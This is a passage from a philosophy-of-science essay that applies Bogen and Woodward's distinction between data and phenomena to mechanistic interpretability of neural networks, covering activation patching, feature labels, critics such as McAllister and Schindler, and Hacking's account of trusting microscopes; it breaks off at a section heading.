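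The recurring pattern is the safest thing to call a phenomenon, but a label can also name one. "Difficulty giving up a failing strategy" was a label for Milner's test scores, and Bogen and Woodward count it as a phenomenon because the difficulty should appear well beyond the tests. A feature label should likewise apply beyond the texts that suggested it. If direction 4,012 represents deception, it should be active on lies told in other languages and in stories without any lawyers, and changing it should affect what the network writes about honesty. Without such tests, the label is only shorthand for the original texts.

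No paper found so far applies Bogen and Woodward's distinction directly to activation records and patching runs, though one may exist. Several come close. Hu and colleagues examine what researchers can conclude about a network from different kinds of evidence, but they draw on neuroscience and do not cite Bogen or Woodward. Williams and colleagues cite Woodward for his later work on causation and intervention. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, recommend studying complex AI systems as biologists study organisms. They describe a cycle in which researchers generate and transform data, look for robust patterns, divide a capacity into smaller functions and assign each function to a part of the system. This cycle is close to an inference from data to phenomena, but it lacks Bogen and Woodward's account of what makes data reliable.

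Applying the distinction to neural networks raises three difficulties: how exact the data are, where their variation comes from, and what place circuits have in an explanation.

### Exact data do not yield features

Researchers can measure a neural network's activations with almost no error, which they cannot do when reading a temperature from a thermometer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, build their account of the field around this fact. They call interpretability "the science of understanding artificial neural phenomena", by analogy with the natural sciences, but find it a strange science because a neural network is both man-made and abstract. The network is a mathematical function, and researchers know all its weights, the numbers fixed by training. They can measure anything inside it exactly, repeat any experiment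 and intervene wherever they like, although in practice rounding can cause tiny differences between machines. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to a physicist who knows every particle and force in the universe and can move each atom at will. Networks are still hard to understand, they write, because the variables that matter are features, which researchers have to posit and discover as physicists did subatomic particles.

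This puts pressure on part of Bogen and Woodward's account. They argued that no theory could systematically explain a single thermometer reading. But anyone who has a network's weights W and an input x can calculate any activation a:

a = g(W, x)

Here g is the sequence of operations that the network's design specifies. In this case researchers can derive the data, but the phenomena remain uncertain.

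The calculation shows in complete detail how the activation depends on the weights and the input, which is one of the two things a systematic explanation should do. The other is to account for many different facts with a few general factors, and a calculation with billions of weights does not identify such factors. Someone could repeat it for every new prompt and get every number right without learning anything general about the network.

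In Woodward's formula for the lead readings, the melting point is one of the causes of each reading, whereas no feature appears in g. The claim that a network has a feature for deception means that some simpler description, with a variable for deception, captures what g does across many inputs. Exact activations on a thousand texts cannot establish that by themselves. The researcher must also make assumptions about the texts she did not run and about which simpler descriptions to consider, and different methods of finding features make different assumptions.

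Woodward's 1989 discussion of error explains why recording activations precisely does little to prevent mistaken claims about phenomena. He says that, apart from fraud, errors in data are mostly mistakes of perception or recording, such as misreading a dial or transposing two digits in a notebook. Claims about phenomena can go wrong in subtler ways, for instance because the investigator missed a confounding factor or analysed the data badly. Saving activations by computer removes most errors in data, although a programmer can still save the wrong layer or token position, but it doesn't prevent errors such as confounding or poor analysis.

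Exact data also make it harder to dismiss anything as noise. For Woodward, deciding what to explain and what to ignore as "mere noise" is an important part of research, especially in young sciences. In a physical experiment, much of the noise comes from the apparatus and has nothing to do with the phenomenon. But when a sparse autoencoder approximates an activation list h as Dz, the remainder h − Dz is part of what the network computed, and later layers receive it. A researcher can fairly ignore it for a given question only after she replaces h with Dz, runs the rest of the network and finds that the behaviour she is studying hardly changes.

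Activation records still do not fully fit Bogen and Woodward's account. They accept that neutral currents must be among the causes of a photograph that is evidence for them. But if a feature is a direction in a network's activations, it is a pattern in the numbers the researcher recorded, so it is hard to see how it could also cause them. Patching runs fit the account better, because the patched head does cause the change in the output. For activation records, it is more natural to use another of Woodward's descriptions, in which a phenomenon is a relatively stable pattern, of some simplicity and generality, that does not depend on one technique of detection. Kästner and Crook also look for patterns, and they count any non-random arrangement in a system as a candidate. There are a great many of these, so experiments have to determine which ones contribute to the network's behaviour.

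### Variation that more prompts do not remove

Unlike the lead readings, the ten patching effects vary because the network handles the prompts differently, not because of random error. If the researcher repeats the run that gave 0.81, she will get 0.81 again. Because measurement error contributes almost nothing, the standard error of 0.03 indicates how well the ten prompts represent all the prompts she might have written from the template, provided that she chose them without favouring any kind.

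Taking the mean also assumes that the prompts have something in common for it to estimate, as the lead readings share a single melting point. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) questions this assumption. Existing methods take a set of prompts for one task and return one circuit, although the network may process some of the prompts by a different mechanism. The paper instead groups prompts that the network seems to process in similar ways, then looks for a circuit in each group. The groups are hypotheses, which the researchers test by checking whether the circuits behave differently across them. In the invented example, five prompts with an effect of 0.93 and five with an effect of 0.33 would also have a mean of 0.63, although no prompt would have that effect.

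The gap between 0.63 and 0.30 is a more serious problem, because it comes from a decision about how to run the experiment. If c stands for the method of corruption, each effect is roughly

e_{i,c} = m_c + u_{i,c}

where m_c is the average effect for that method and u_{i,c} is how far prompt i departs from it. More prompts give a better estimate of m_c. They do nothing to show whether there is a single m, the true importance of the head, which both methods estimate with different biases.

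Hu and colleagues' first principle, which they call Principle 0, is that researchers should ask how much an interpretation depends on how they measured. They cite Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda, who found that activation patching results can vary with the corruption method and the output measure. They also mention methods that produce pictures of what a network responds to, which can look convincing even when they have little to do with its computation. They conclude that measurements are not neutral and that the choices behind them are part of the evidence.

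They cite the physicist Percy Bridgman for this, among others. He argued in 1927 that the meaning of a scientific concept lies in the operations used to measure it. On a strict reading of Bridgman, 0.63 and 0.30 do not conflict, because they are correct measurements of two different quantities, "effect under swapped names" and "effect under a third name". Bogen and Woodward would suspect an artifact, because the result varies so much with the method of detection. For Woodward, a real phenomenon gives different techniques and different data a common interpretation.

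Bogen and Woodward's rule seems the better guide, and it implies that the 63% figure depends on the patching method as well as the network, though the head may still have a function. The weaker claim that restoring the head moves the answer towards "Mary" under both methods still holds, and a claim about rank might too, if the head ranks above most others each time. The researcher could also try to explain the difference between the results, perhaps by the suggestion that later layers use the head only when something has detected a repeated name. She could test this by patching the head together with whatever detects the repetition. If the effect under the third-name method then rose towards 0.63, both results would support a single, more detailed claim. She should not report only 0.63 ± 0.03, since a reader would take it to mean that she knows the head's importance to within a few percentage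 points.

If two methods give different melting points for lead, at least one of them is wrong, because everyone agrees that both are meant to measure the same quantity. Researchers can't draw that conclusion about two patching methods that give different results until they have established that both are meant to measure the same thing. How serious this problem is for published circuits depends on how much those circuits change with the method, which has to be tested by experiment.

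### Whether a circuit is explained or does the explaining

In Bogen and Woodward's account, theories explain phenomena, but researchers usually offer a circuit as an explanation of something else. Williams and colleagues, following philosophers who study mechanisms, define phenomena as events, behaviours or conditions that need explaining. By that definition, the network answering "Mary" is the phenomenon, and the circuit is the mechanism that explains it. The researcher's knowledge of the behaviour still provides data about which mechanisms are plausible.

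Kästner and Crook discuss the case of CLIP, an image model that learned to predict which text accompanied an image on the internet. If somebody stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP would classify the apple as a phone. One such mistake is a piece of data. The tendency to go by the written label rather than the object is a phenomenon, since it recurs with other objects and words. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text, which made the mistakes easy to explain and predict. The neurons are part of the explanation of the phenomenon, but researchers also discovered them from separate data, and one can ask why training produced them.

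Something can therefore be a phenomenon in relation to one question and an explanation in relation to another. Neutral currents are both in Bogen and Woodward's account. The Weinberg-Salam theory explained them, and they helped to cause the events in the photographs. Bogen and Woodward do not restrict phenomena to one kind of thing, so their view allows a circuit to be one. The analogy is incomplete because the Weinberg-Salam theory existed before the experiment and predicted a definite ratio of neutral-current to charged-current events, while interpretability has no comparable theory that predicts which circuits a network will learn. Circuits are still potential objects of systematic explanation, which is all that Woodward's definition of a phenomenon requires.

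Establishing a circuit as a phenomenon requires showing that certain components reliably matter to a behaviour. Using it as a systematic explanation takes more evidence, because the researcher must also show in detail how the behaviour depends on those components. Woodward's example of such an explanation outside physics is haemoglobin. Biologists cannot derive its behaviour from general laws, but they can show how particular changes in the molecule's structure alter the blood's capacity to carry oxygen. Bogen and Woodward similarly describe how damage to one region of the brain leads to a shortage of dopamine in others and so to the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. An explanation based on a circuit would need roughly this much detail. A claim that one head detects the repeated name and another suppresses it might be detailed enough, if experiments confirmed both parts, but a claim that twelve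 particular heads matter would not be.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a trained network already contains an explanation of its own behaviour in its internal computations, and that interpretability should extract it. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful only to the extent that it also predicts the intermediate activations, so that its value s_i at each layer i closely matches the network's own x_i. A lookup table of the network's answers would be behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful, because it does not predict those activations.

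This definition conflicts with Bogen and Woodward because it requires an explanation to reproduce the data. They thought this was usually impossible and, for a thermometer reading, pointless. For a neural network, it is possible because the activations contain so little noise, and worthwhile because an explanation that got them badly wrong would describe a different way of reaching the same answers. But matching every activation closely would eventually mean copying the network, which explains nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi avoid this by requiring a good explanation to compress what it explains into a form people can understand. Close matching then trades off against compression, and the definition alone does not determine how to balance them.

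Hu and colleagues propose five further principles that separate the claims involved in moving from a component to an explanation. They first treat the choice of what to study, whether a neuron, a feature, a head or a circuit, as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, researchers can decode an animal's task from a population of neurons even after excluding every neuron that is individually selective for it, so recording only selective neurons would miss this information. The researcher then has to show that the network uses the information she has found, since it may play no part in the behaviour. In human vision, information about an object's category is present across much of the visual system, but only some of it predicts how people classify the object.

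Finding that a component has an effect does not show what it does. Hu and colleagues ask researchers to state the operation they think the component performs and to predict which later quantities an intervention on it should change and which it should not. In the example with the names, a head that signals which name is repeated should affect the choice between Mary and John but not the choice between "store" and "park" as the place they went. A head that only makes the network more confident would affect both.

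They treat the organisation of components as another separate claim, and illustrate it with an experiment on mice. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in both halves of its motor cortex show activity that predicts which way it will move. Silencing one half disturbed the activity there, but it quickly recovered. When the experimenters silenced both halves, the activity did not recover by the end of the waiting period, and they inferred that either half can maintain the plan and restore the other. Silencing only one half would have wrongly suggested that the activity there did not matter to the plan. The same could happen with two attention heads that can each compensate for the other, so patching or ablating heads one at a time is not enough to recover a circuit.

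Their last principle is to look for what stays the same when the conditions or the network change, and to revise the choice of what to study if it was something else. They cite findings that a circuit's algorithm can stay fairly constant during training and across networks of different sizes, even when different heads carry it out. If that holds generally, the algorithm recurs in many networks, which makes it a better candidate for a phenomenon in Bogen and Woodward's sense than any list of heads, which describes only one network.

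## Critics who say that choices or theories decide what the phenomena are

If the same algorithm recurs in many networks, as Hu and colleagues suggest, Bogen and Woodward would say that it exists regardless of who investigates it. Some philosophers argue instead that investigators decide which patterns count as phenomena, and others that the theory under test helps to decide. Two papers go further and argue that scientists can often do without the category of phenomena. Woodward answered some of these critics in his 2011 restatement of the distinction.

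### One data set, endlessly many patterns

McAllister (1997), in *Phenomena and Patterns in Data Sets*, accepts that theories explain phenomena rather than data, and that phenomena correspond to patterns in data. He thinks anyone who accepts this must give up the idea that phenomena exist independently of investigators.

His argument starts from arithmetic. Any set of numbers equals any pattern you like plus whatever is left over:

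d_i = p_i + r_i

McAllister treats each reading as the sum of the value that a pattern gives for it and a remainder, which he calls noise. Suppose five readings for the melting point of lead are 327.3, 327.6, 327.9, 327.4 and 327.3 °C. They fit a constant 327.5 with remainders of −0.2, 0.1, 0.4, −0.1 and −0.2. They also fit a constant 627.5 with remainders of about −300, or a jagged line through all five points with no remainder. By noise McAllister means only the mathematical difference between pattern and data, not measurement error, so correcting every error would not reduce the number of patterns. Weather records likewise contain daily, yearly and century-long cycles, each with its own level of noise.

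Bogen and Woodward therefore have to say which patterns correspond to phenomena. They can't say that these are the patterns our theories explain, because they also say that phenomena are what theories explain, so the answer would be circular. Woodward suggested in 1989 that the right patterns are stable, recurrent, and fairly simple and general. McAllister replies that infinitely many patterns meet any such condition if the noise has no limit, and that somebody has to decide how simple is simple enough. Limiting the noise would reduce the number of patterns. But a limit of zero leaves only the pattern that reproduces every reading, which makes phenomena the same as data, and investigators would have to choose any other limit, which would settle what phenomena there are.

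McAllister also considers how Bogen and Woodward might respond. They might say that investigators may expect a horizontal line in the lead data because they hold a theory of molecular structure. He says this explains why investigators believe in the pattern, but not how it differs from the others. He also rejects the reply that phenomena cause their patterns, since phenomena presumably help to cause every pattern in the data, and no pattern is caused by a single phenomenon alone. Woodward had compared detecting a phenomenon to adjusting a faulty radio until your favourite station comes through. McAllister objects that a broadcast is recognisably the thing to listen to, while nothing in a scientific data set marks out one pattern in this way.

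McAllister proposes that the world is a complicated causal mechanism that produces data, and that "phenomenon" is a label investigators give to the patterns they want to explain. One scientist may study the nearly constant melting point of lead, and another how it varies with air pressure or a magnetic field. Kepler took the phenomenon to be that planets move in ellipses, with some noise, while Newton took it to be that other bodies pull the planets into slightly different curves, with less noise. McAllister accepts that the planets moved in the same way for both men. On his account, there are as many phenomena as investigators choose to pick out.

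Woodward replies that an investigator's interests determine which question she asks, but not its answer. If she asks for the melting point of lead, her answer depends on assumptions about error, which are true or false whatever she wants. To conclude from the five readings that lead melts at 327.5 °C, she has to assume that the errors are small and tend to cancel. To conclude that it melts at 627.5 °C, she would have to assume that the thermometer always reads 300 degrees too low, and she could refute that by putting it in boiling water.

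The reply works because Woodward and McAllister mean different things by "noise". McAllister means whatever is left when a pattern is subtracted from the data, while Woodward means the effects of other causes, which people can investigate. This difference also helps with one of McAllister's own examples, the Franck–Hertz experiment, in which electrons pass through mercury vapour and the current falls sharply at intervals of about 4.9 volts as the voltage rises. McAllister says that physicists chose to see a curve with evenly spaced peaks instead of a straight line plus noise. But if they had chosen the line, the "noise" would have had the same peaks in every run, and accidental errors do not keep recurring at the same voltages.

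Woodward (2000), in *Data, Phenomena, and Reliability*, had already held that data are evidence for a conclusion when the conclusion depends in the right way on the phenomenon, so that if the phenomenon had been different, the investigator would have reached a different conclusion. Someone who can adjust the remainder at will could go on concluding 627.5 whatever the thermometer showed.

McAllister's argument about the planets is stronger, because several patterns in the same data can each deserve an explanation. But Kepler's ellipses and Newton's curves hardly conflict, since Newton's theory also explains why ellipses fit so well. Bogen and Woodward can accept both as phenomena. McAllister thinks they cannot accept many patterns as phenomena, because he takes them to hold that the world contains few phenomena. The clearest statement of that view he quotes is from another philosopher, James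 Robert Brown, and Bogen and Woodward's argument doesn't seem to depend on it.

McAllister later took a more extreme position. In *What do patterns in empirical data tell us about the structure of the world?* (2011), he argues that every pattern in a data set is evidence of a structure in the world, however much of the data it leaves as noise, and that the world must therefore contain all possible structures. In 1997 he had considered one view of phenomena untenable because it implied infinitely many of them. On his new view, investigators no longer decide what exists, but evidence cannot rule anything out.

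Another way to compare patterns is by how much they shorten a description of the data. Writing "327.5" once, followed by a thousand small differences, takes fewer digits than writing out a thousand readings. McAllister claimed that scientific data sets cannot be shortened like this, and Charles Twardy, Steve Gardner and David Dowe replied in 2005 that they can. Comparing the total length of each pattern and the differences from it ranks some patterns above others without anyone setting a limit on the noise. The ranking still depends somewhat on the language of the description, so the investigator has less freedom but still has some.

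If McAllister is right, a researcher who sets a sparse autoencoder's dictionary size and sparsity penalty has decided which features the network has rather than discovered them.

### When the theory under test helps to judge the data

Schindler (2011), in *Bogen and Woodward's data-phenomena distinction*, objects to their claim that scientists can show their data to be reliable without using the theory they want to test. He argues from two historical cases that this is unrealistic, and that theory had a much stronger influence in these cases than the influence on perception that Hanson and Kuhn described.

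Schindler uses the magnetism of the sea floor to show that scientists can ignore data that look irrelevant from their theoretical point of view. Ocean exploration in the 1950s revealed that the rocks of the sea floor have magnetic patterns like a zebra's stripes. USGS's *Magnetic stripes and isotopic clocks* notes that these resembled nothing known from the continents. Arthur Raff and Ronald Mason mapped the stripes in the north-eastern Pacific by towing a magnetometer back and forth. The geologist Lawrence Morley later wrote, in *The Zebra Pattern*, that their 1961 map set off the work that led to the theory of plate tectonics. Morley, and separately Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews, explained the stripes by supposing that new rock forms at ridges in the ocean floor, takes on the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools, and moves outwards. Because the field reverses from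 time to time, neighbouring strips have opposite magnetism. A geologist who believed that the ocean floor did not move had much less reason to think the stripes important.

The other case is the discovery of neutral currents, Bogen and Woodward's own main example. In *How to Discern a Physical Effect from Background Noise*, Schindler (2008) argues that statistics and other reasoning from the data upwards could not separate neutral currents from the background, and that physicists accepted the currents as real only because the Weinberg-Salam theory gave them a further reason to. He does not conclude that the result was a social construction, and he rejects the relativism that Andrew Pickering drew from the same history. But if he is right, Bogen and Woodward lose their best evidence that data can be shown to be reliable without the theory under test.

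The history gives Schindler some support. Galison notes that both groups had built their experiments for other purposes. Physicists made little effort to test theories like Weinberg and Salam's until Gerard 't Hooft and Martinus Veltman proved that such theories were renormalizable, which roughly means that they give finite predictions. The theory clearly influenced when physicists looked for neutral currents, though it is less clear that it influenced what they found. David Cline, a leading member of the American group, had long believed that neutral currents did not exist, and by late 1973 his group had a good deal to gain from being right about that. On 10 December he wrote in a memorandum, "At present, I do not see how to make this effect go away." Schindler's claim is about why physicists in general accepted the result, and one physicist's change of mind doesn't settle that, but Cline's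 is hard to explain by loyalty to the theory.

Woodward replies that a theory can motivate an experiment, supply the terms for describing its result, and even add to the reasons for believing that result, without determining what the result is. His example is Arthur Eddington's test of general relativity during the solar eclipse of 1919. Einstein's theory predicted that the sun would bend starlight passing its edge by 1.75 seconds of arc, while a calculation from Newtonian physics gave half as much. Eddington made the observations because of Einstein's theory, and it is natural to describe the result in that theory's terms, as the bending of light by gravity. But to calculate the size of the shift from photographs of stars, the astronomers needed assumptions about telescopes and photographic plates, and did not have to assume that Einstein was right.

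The expeditions' three instruments gave values of about 2.0, 1.6 and 0.9, the last of which favoured Newton. The astronomers gave that value little weight because the instrument's star images were blurred and they thought the sun's heat had distorted a mirror. This is the kind of decision Schindler worries about, and Eddington's enthusiasm for general relativity may have made it easier. But the astronomers had a reason that a supporter of Newton could check by looking at the plates.

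Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge is a harder case for Woodward, because there the theory is part of the inference. Millikan assumed that every charge q is a whole number n of units of size e:

q = n × e

Millikan assumed that electric charge comes in units and used the assumption to find e, the size of the unit. The result then served as evidence that charge does come in units. Woodward thinks this kind of circularity is often harmless. He considers it vicious only when using the theory guarantees that the evidence will support it, so that any possible data would have given a favourable result.

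Rough figures show how Millikan's experiment passes the test. The unit of charge is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. Suppose he could measure a charge to within 0.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. If charge could take any value, a drop's charge would fall that close to a whole multiple of the unit about one time in eight, and ten drops in a row would do so about once in a billion attempts. So the measurements could easily have gone against him. But if he had let the unit be as small as 0.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, every possible charge would have been that close to a multiple, and the experiment could not have failed. Whether an experiment passes therefore depends on how much freedom the investigator has to adjust the theory, as well as on whether she assumes it.

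Woodward's test is less useful against the kind of theory-ladenness in the sea-floor case, because it applies to inferences that someone has made, and scientists who ignore data make no inference from them. The best reply is probably that records can outlast the theory that made them look unimportant. The stripes were still on the map when Morley, Vine and Matthews needed them, just as the events without muons were still on the film at CERN. If somebody keeps the records and somebody else has a different idea, such neglect affects when a discovery is made more than what is discovered.

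For circuits, Schindler's argument would mean that a researcher may dismiss patching runs as failed experiments when they don't show the mechanism she expects. She would therefore need a reason for leaving them out that someone who doubts the mechanism could check.

### Whether statistics already has the distinction

Bruce Glymour (2000), in *Data and Phenomena: A Distinction Reconsidered*, thinks the distinction that McAllister and his opponents argue about is unnecessary. He also denies that the evidence for theories has to be theory-laden in the way McAllister's account implies. He limits his argument to statistical inference, in which researchers use a sample, such as the readings they have taken, to learn about a population, such as all the readings the same procedure would give.

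He argues that the distinction between data and phenomena is unnecessary. *The Interplay of Data, Models, and Theories in Machine Learning* (Norelli, Votsis and Williamson, 2025) presents his argument as a dilemma. If the distinction matches the one between sample and population, Bogen and Woodward have given a new name to something statisticians already had. If it doesn't, statisticians can still get from samples to populations without it.

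The two distinctions match in the simplest version of the lead experiment, where the errors cancel and the average of all possible readings is the melting point. They differ when the investigator always notices the change of colour late. If lead melts at 327.5 °C and noticing late adds 0.4 °C to every reading, the average of all possible readings is 327.9 °C.

Glymour's second alternative seems right, but it doesn't show that the distinction is useless. The investigator wants to know the temperature at which lead melts, and she can correctly infer the population of readings without finding that out. Glymour could answer that statisticians have a term for the true melting point as well. They call it a latent variable, a quantity that nobody measures directly but that affects what people do measure. That is a fair reply, and it suggests that Bogen and Woodward's contribution is less a new category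 than the advice to look for different methods when a larger sample can't help.

It may also be a mistake to treat phenomena as patterns in data sets. Apel (2011), in *On the meaning and the epistemological relevance*, attributes that reading to McAllister and Glymour and rejects it. He takes phenomena to be states of affairs that have a particular role in scientific practice and towards which scientists take a special attitude. On this view, the existence of endlessly many patterns does not imply endlessly many phenomena, since most patterns have no role in anybody's research. But the view also makes what counts as a phenomenon depend on context, which brings Apel closer to McAllister than he may want to be. Apel agrees less with Bogen and Woodward about the distinction's wider importance, and denies that it refutes Bas van Fraassen's view that we need not believe what theories say about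 unobservable things.

If Glymour is right, the researcher who found mean patching effects of 0.63 and 0.30 could report them as facts about two populations of runs and leave the word "circuit" out.

### When several causes would produce the same data

The philosopher Michela Massimi takes a middle position, which she calls Kantian. Kant held that our experience of objects depends both on what we receive through the senses and on the concepts we bring to it. Massimi holds that scientists need concepts to turn data into a phenomenon, and that the data constrain what they may conclude. On her view, phenomena are neither ready-made in the world nor simply stipulated by investigators.

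Her argument rests on cases in which several causes could have produced the same effect. In a 2004 passage quoted in Evolving Thoughts' *50 words for snow*, she says that to find out which cause was at work, scientists have to rely on a scientific theory's description of what each candidate can do. The essay agrees that we need some prior understanding of the causes of what we observe.

Another critic, Greg Lusk, used an example from atmospheric science in 2021, as Norelli and colleagues report. Researchers measure which wavelengths of light the air absorbs to work out how much of each gas is present at each height. Quite different mixtures can produce nearly the same measurements, so the data alone do not determine the mixture. Researchers start from a possible mixture, use a theory of how radiation passes through air to calculate what the instrument should record, and compare the result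 with the actual measurements. Lusk argued that theories can therefore explain data in some detail, which Bogen and Woodward had thought generally unnecessary.

Concepts can also differ between groups of scientists. Norelli and colleagues cite Sabina Leonelli's 2009 argument that biologists attach standard labels to data so that people in other fields can use the data as evidence for new claims. But those people may understand the labels differently. "Pathogen" and "cell wall", for instance, mean different things to communities that work on different organisms.

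Woodward's account is compatible with much of this, because he already accepts that every inference from data needs assumptions from outside the data. It matters where those assumptions come from. Fry and Haidt needed a description of how neutrons behave, but they took it from measurements on protons, not from the Weinberg-Salam theory. Likewise, the atmospheric scientist relies on the theory of radiation but isn't testing it. Scientists can also establish an effect before they can name its cause, as the CERN team did.

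Massimi's argument is therefore strongest when the rival causes fit the data equally well and nobody has an independent description of them. Feature labels are close to this situation. The activations that suggest "deception" might fit "courtroom vocabulary" or "false belief" just as well, so on her view the researcher's own concepts are part of what makes the feature a feature of deception.

### Models inferred directly from data

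McAllister, Schindler and Massimi all think more is needed to get from data to phenomena than Bogen and Woodward do. Norelli and colleagues argue that with machine learning, scientists can infer theoretical models directly from data and use the models to predict data, without assuming a phenomenon in between.

Two of their cases concern lung cancer. In the first, a team trained a neural network on scans of small lung growths labeled malignant or benign, and won a 2017 competition. Given a random malignant growth and a random benign one, networks of this type rate the malignant one as more dangerous about nine times in ten. The winning network could still tell malignant from benign growths when the researchers matched the two groups for size, which doctors usually treat as the main sign of cancer. In the second case, Elinor Nemlander and colleagues trained a model made of many small decision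 rules on patients' smoking history and reported symptoms. It identified chest pain as an important sign, to which older models had given too little weight.

The third case uses causal Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with probabilities attached. In the usual textbook example, clouds (C) affect whether someone turns on a sprinkler (S) and whether it rains (R), and both affect whether the grass is wet (W). If each variable depends only on its direct causes once these are known, apart from its own effects, the probability of any combination is

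P(C, S, R, W) = P(C) × P(S | C) × P(R | C) × P(W | S, R)

where P(S | C) means the probability of S given C. Researchers can use such a model to predict what would happen if they intervened, for example by leaving the sprinkler off. Yifan Xue and colleagues used an algorithm to learn causal links of this kind between genetic changes and gene activity in tumours. They divided breast cancers into five groups with different mechanisms, and glioblastomas, a type of brain tumour, into six.

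Norelli and colleagues anticipate the objection that a model is not a theory. They answer that anything that can represent, generalise and explain is a theory, and that models can do this, even if most have a narrower scope. They admit that this is hard to show for the neural network, because nobody can easily tell which aspects of a growth it uses. They say the network explains only in a minimal sense, in that doctors can learn from it that something other than size must matter.

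These cases count against the 1988 claim that theories typically cannot predict or explain data. But they do not contradict the weaker claim Woodward defended in 2011, that scientists can often show data to be reliable without a theory that explains them.

The phenomena probably haven't disappeared either. The lung network learned from labels, and before training began, doctors had inferred whether each growth was malignant by examining tissue or following the patient over time. Malignancy is a stable condition that doctors can detect in several ways, which makes it a fair candidate for a phenomenon. The assumptions also remain. Norelli and colleagues say only that the models are "largely data-driven", and they mention settings that researchers choose, such as how fast the model learns. The causal networks need the further assumption about direct causes, which fails if an unrecorded cause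 affects two of the variables.

Predicting new data is a real test, but it doesn't rule out artifacts. Suppose most of the malignant growths had been scanned at one hospital, whose machine leaves a faint mark on its images. A network that learned to detect the mark would predict malignancy very well in new scans from the same hospitals. The researchers would find the mistake only by testing the network on scans from elsewhere or by finding out what it responds to.

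Norelli and colleagues hope that better tools will open up such networks. One that they describe, integrated gradients, scores each part of an input by gradually changing a reference input x′ into the real input x and adding up the effect on the output F along the way:

score_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here α runs from 0, the reference, to 1, the real input. A black reference image may give different scores from a blurred scan. The choice of reference matters for the same reason as the choice of corrupted prompt in a patching experiment. To find out what a model has learned from data, researchers have to produce further data about the model, and Bogen and Woodward's questions about reliability apply to those data.

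By the standard of Norelli and colleagues, a sparse autoencoder's dictionary would already be a theoretical model inferred directly from activations. But its success in reconstructing new activations would not show that the network uses the directions in the dictionary.

### What experiments on networks can decide

Three of Woodward's disagreements with his critics are about science in general but raise questions that researchers can test on neural networks. Woodward's answer to Schindler depends on whether a method could have failed. If a procedure for finding features or circuits would report some even in a network that had learned nothing, its findings are no better than Millikan's would have been with a unit of 0.2. Glymour's argument raises the question of whether a circuit still appears when the measurement changes, because a circuit that appears only with one kind of corrupted prompt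 may only be a fact about runs of that kind. McAllister and Massimi both raise the question of whether one set of features fits the activations best, or whether several fit equally well and the researcher has to choose.

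## What microscopy shows about trusting an instrument

Biologists faced similar questions about the microscope, which they used for about two centuries with a mistaken theory of how it worked. Some of what they reported came from the instrument or from the way they had prepared the specimen. In "Microscopes", a chapter of *Representing and Intervening* (1983), Ian Hacking explains how microscopists learned to tell real structures from artifacts. Bogen and Woodward rely on this argument, which Hacking first published in 1981 as "Do We See Through a Microscope?". Interpretability researchers often compare their tools to microscopes, so it matters why biologists came to trust microscopes.

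### How microscopists came to believe what they saw

Before 1873 most people thought of a microscope as a strong magnifying glass. Some parts of the specimen absorb light, others let it through, and the lenses enlarge the pattern of dark and bright patches. Ernst Abbe, who worked for the lens maker Carl Zeiss, showed that this is wrong for fine detail. He studied the closely spaced lines on diatoms, which are tiny sea organisms, and on artificial gratings. Light that passes through such lines spreads out at particular angles. If the light has wavelength λ and comes straight up through lines a distance d apart, the first of these diffracted rays leaves at an angle θ, where

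sin θ = λ / (n × d)

Here n is the refractive index of whatever lies between the specimen and the lens, which is 1 for air and about 1.5 for oil. Abbe realised that the lens has to collect this ray as well as the light that goes straight through, because the two together form the image of the lines. For green light with a wavelength of 0.5 micrometres and lines 1 micrometre apart, the ray leaves at 30 degrees in air, and a good lens will collect it. With lines 0.4 micrometres apart, sin θ would have to be 1.25, which is impossible, so in air the ray does not exist and the lines disappear. In oil, sin θ falls to about 0.83 and the angle is about 56 degrees, so a wide enough lens will show the lines.

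Abbe's theory changed very little of what people believed about specimens. Hacking says they had been right to believe much of what they saw, though they had only a poor and mistaken theory to support it. As late as 1910, the best English microscopes, which craftsmen had built mostly by trial and error, were as good as those from Zeiss. Similarly, users of the later field emission microscope, which produces pictures of large molecules, first thought the pictures showed the molecules' shadows. They went on trusting the same pictures after learning that they showed diffraction.

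Early microscopes did not deserve trust in general. In 1800 the anatomist Xavier Bichat would not allow one in his laboratory because he thought that each observer saw something different in the blur. Hacking considers this perfectly sensible. Microscopists in the 1860s were still arguing about globules that turned out to be artifacts. Most living matter is transparent, so the great advance after 1870 owed at least as much to new dyes as to Abbe's work, but the dyes poisoned the cells and often damaged them. Hacking's grounds for trust apply mainly to later instruments.

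One reason to trust an instrument is that another instrument with different physics shows the same thing. A low-powered electron microscope shows small dots in blood platelets, called dense bodies simply because they are dense to electrons. Hacking's mentor Richard Skaer suspected they were artifacts. He mounted slices of platelet on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square, so that he could find the same piece of cell again, and photographed them with the electron microscope. He then prepared the specimens with the most striking arrangements of dots for a fluorescence microscope, which records the light that stained material gives off. The dots were in the same places in both sets of pictures, and within five minutes of examining them Skaer knew he had been wrong.

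Fluorescence and the passage of electrons through a specimen have almost nothing in common, so it would be an absurd coincidence if both kept producing the same arrangement of dots when the cell contained no such structure. Hacking insists that this argument is modest, because it does not require knowing what dense bodies are or do, and it does not infer that a theory of platelets is true from how well it explains the pictures.

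Microscopists can also interfere with the specimen. To inject fluid into one part of a cell, a microscopist watches a glass needle she made herself go through the cell wall while she turns a screw on a plunger visible to the naked eye. The fluid comes out where and when she expects. Hacking says that on his own attempt he burst the cell and had to start again, as can also happen with real objects.

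The lettered grids provide another check. Manufacturers draw a large grid in ink, shrink it photographically and deposit metal on the result. Any of a dozen kinds of microscope then shows the original letters.

Hacking doesn't think any of this is conclusive, and he adds that pictures are only a small part of the evidence. In 1947 *Life* magazine printed an electron micrograph on its cover as the first photograph of the gene. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent later said the title made no sense at the time, given how little anyone understood about genes. A picture can show a real structure even if its label is unjustified, and the same problem arises when a direction in a network's activations is called "deception".

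### Why Bogen and Woodward do not call it seeing

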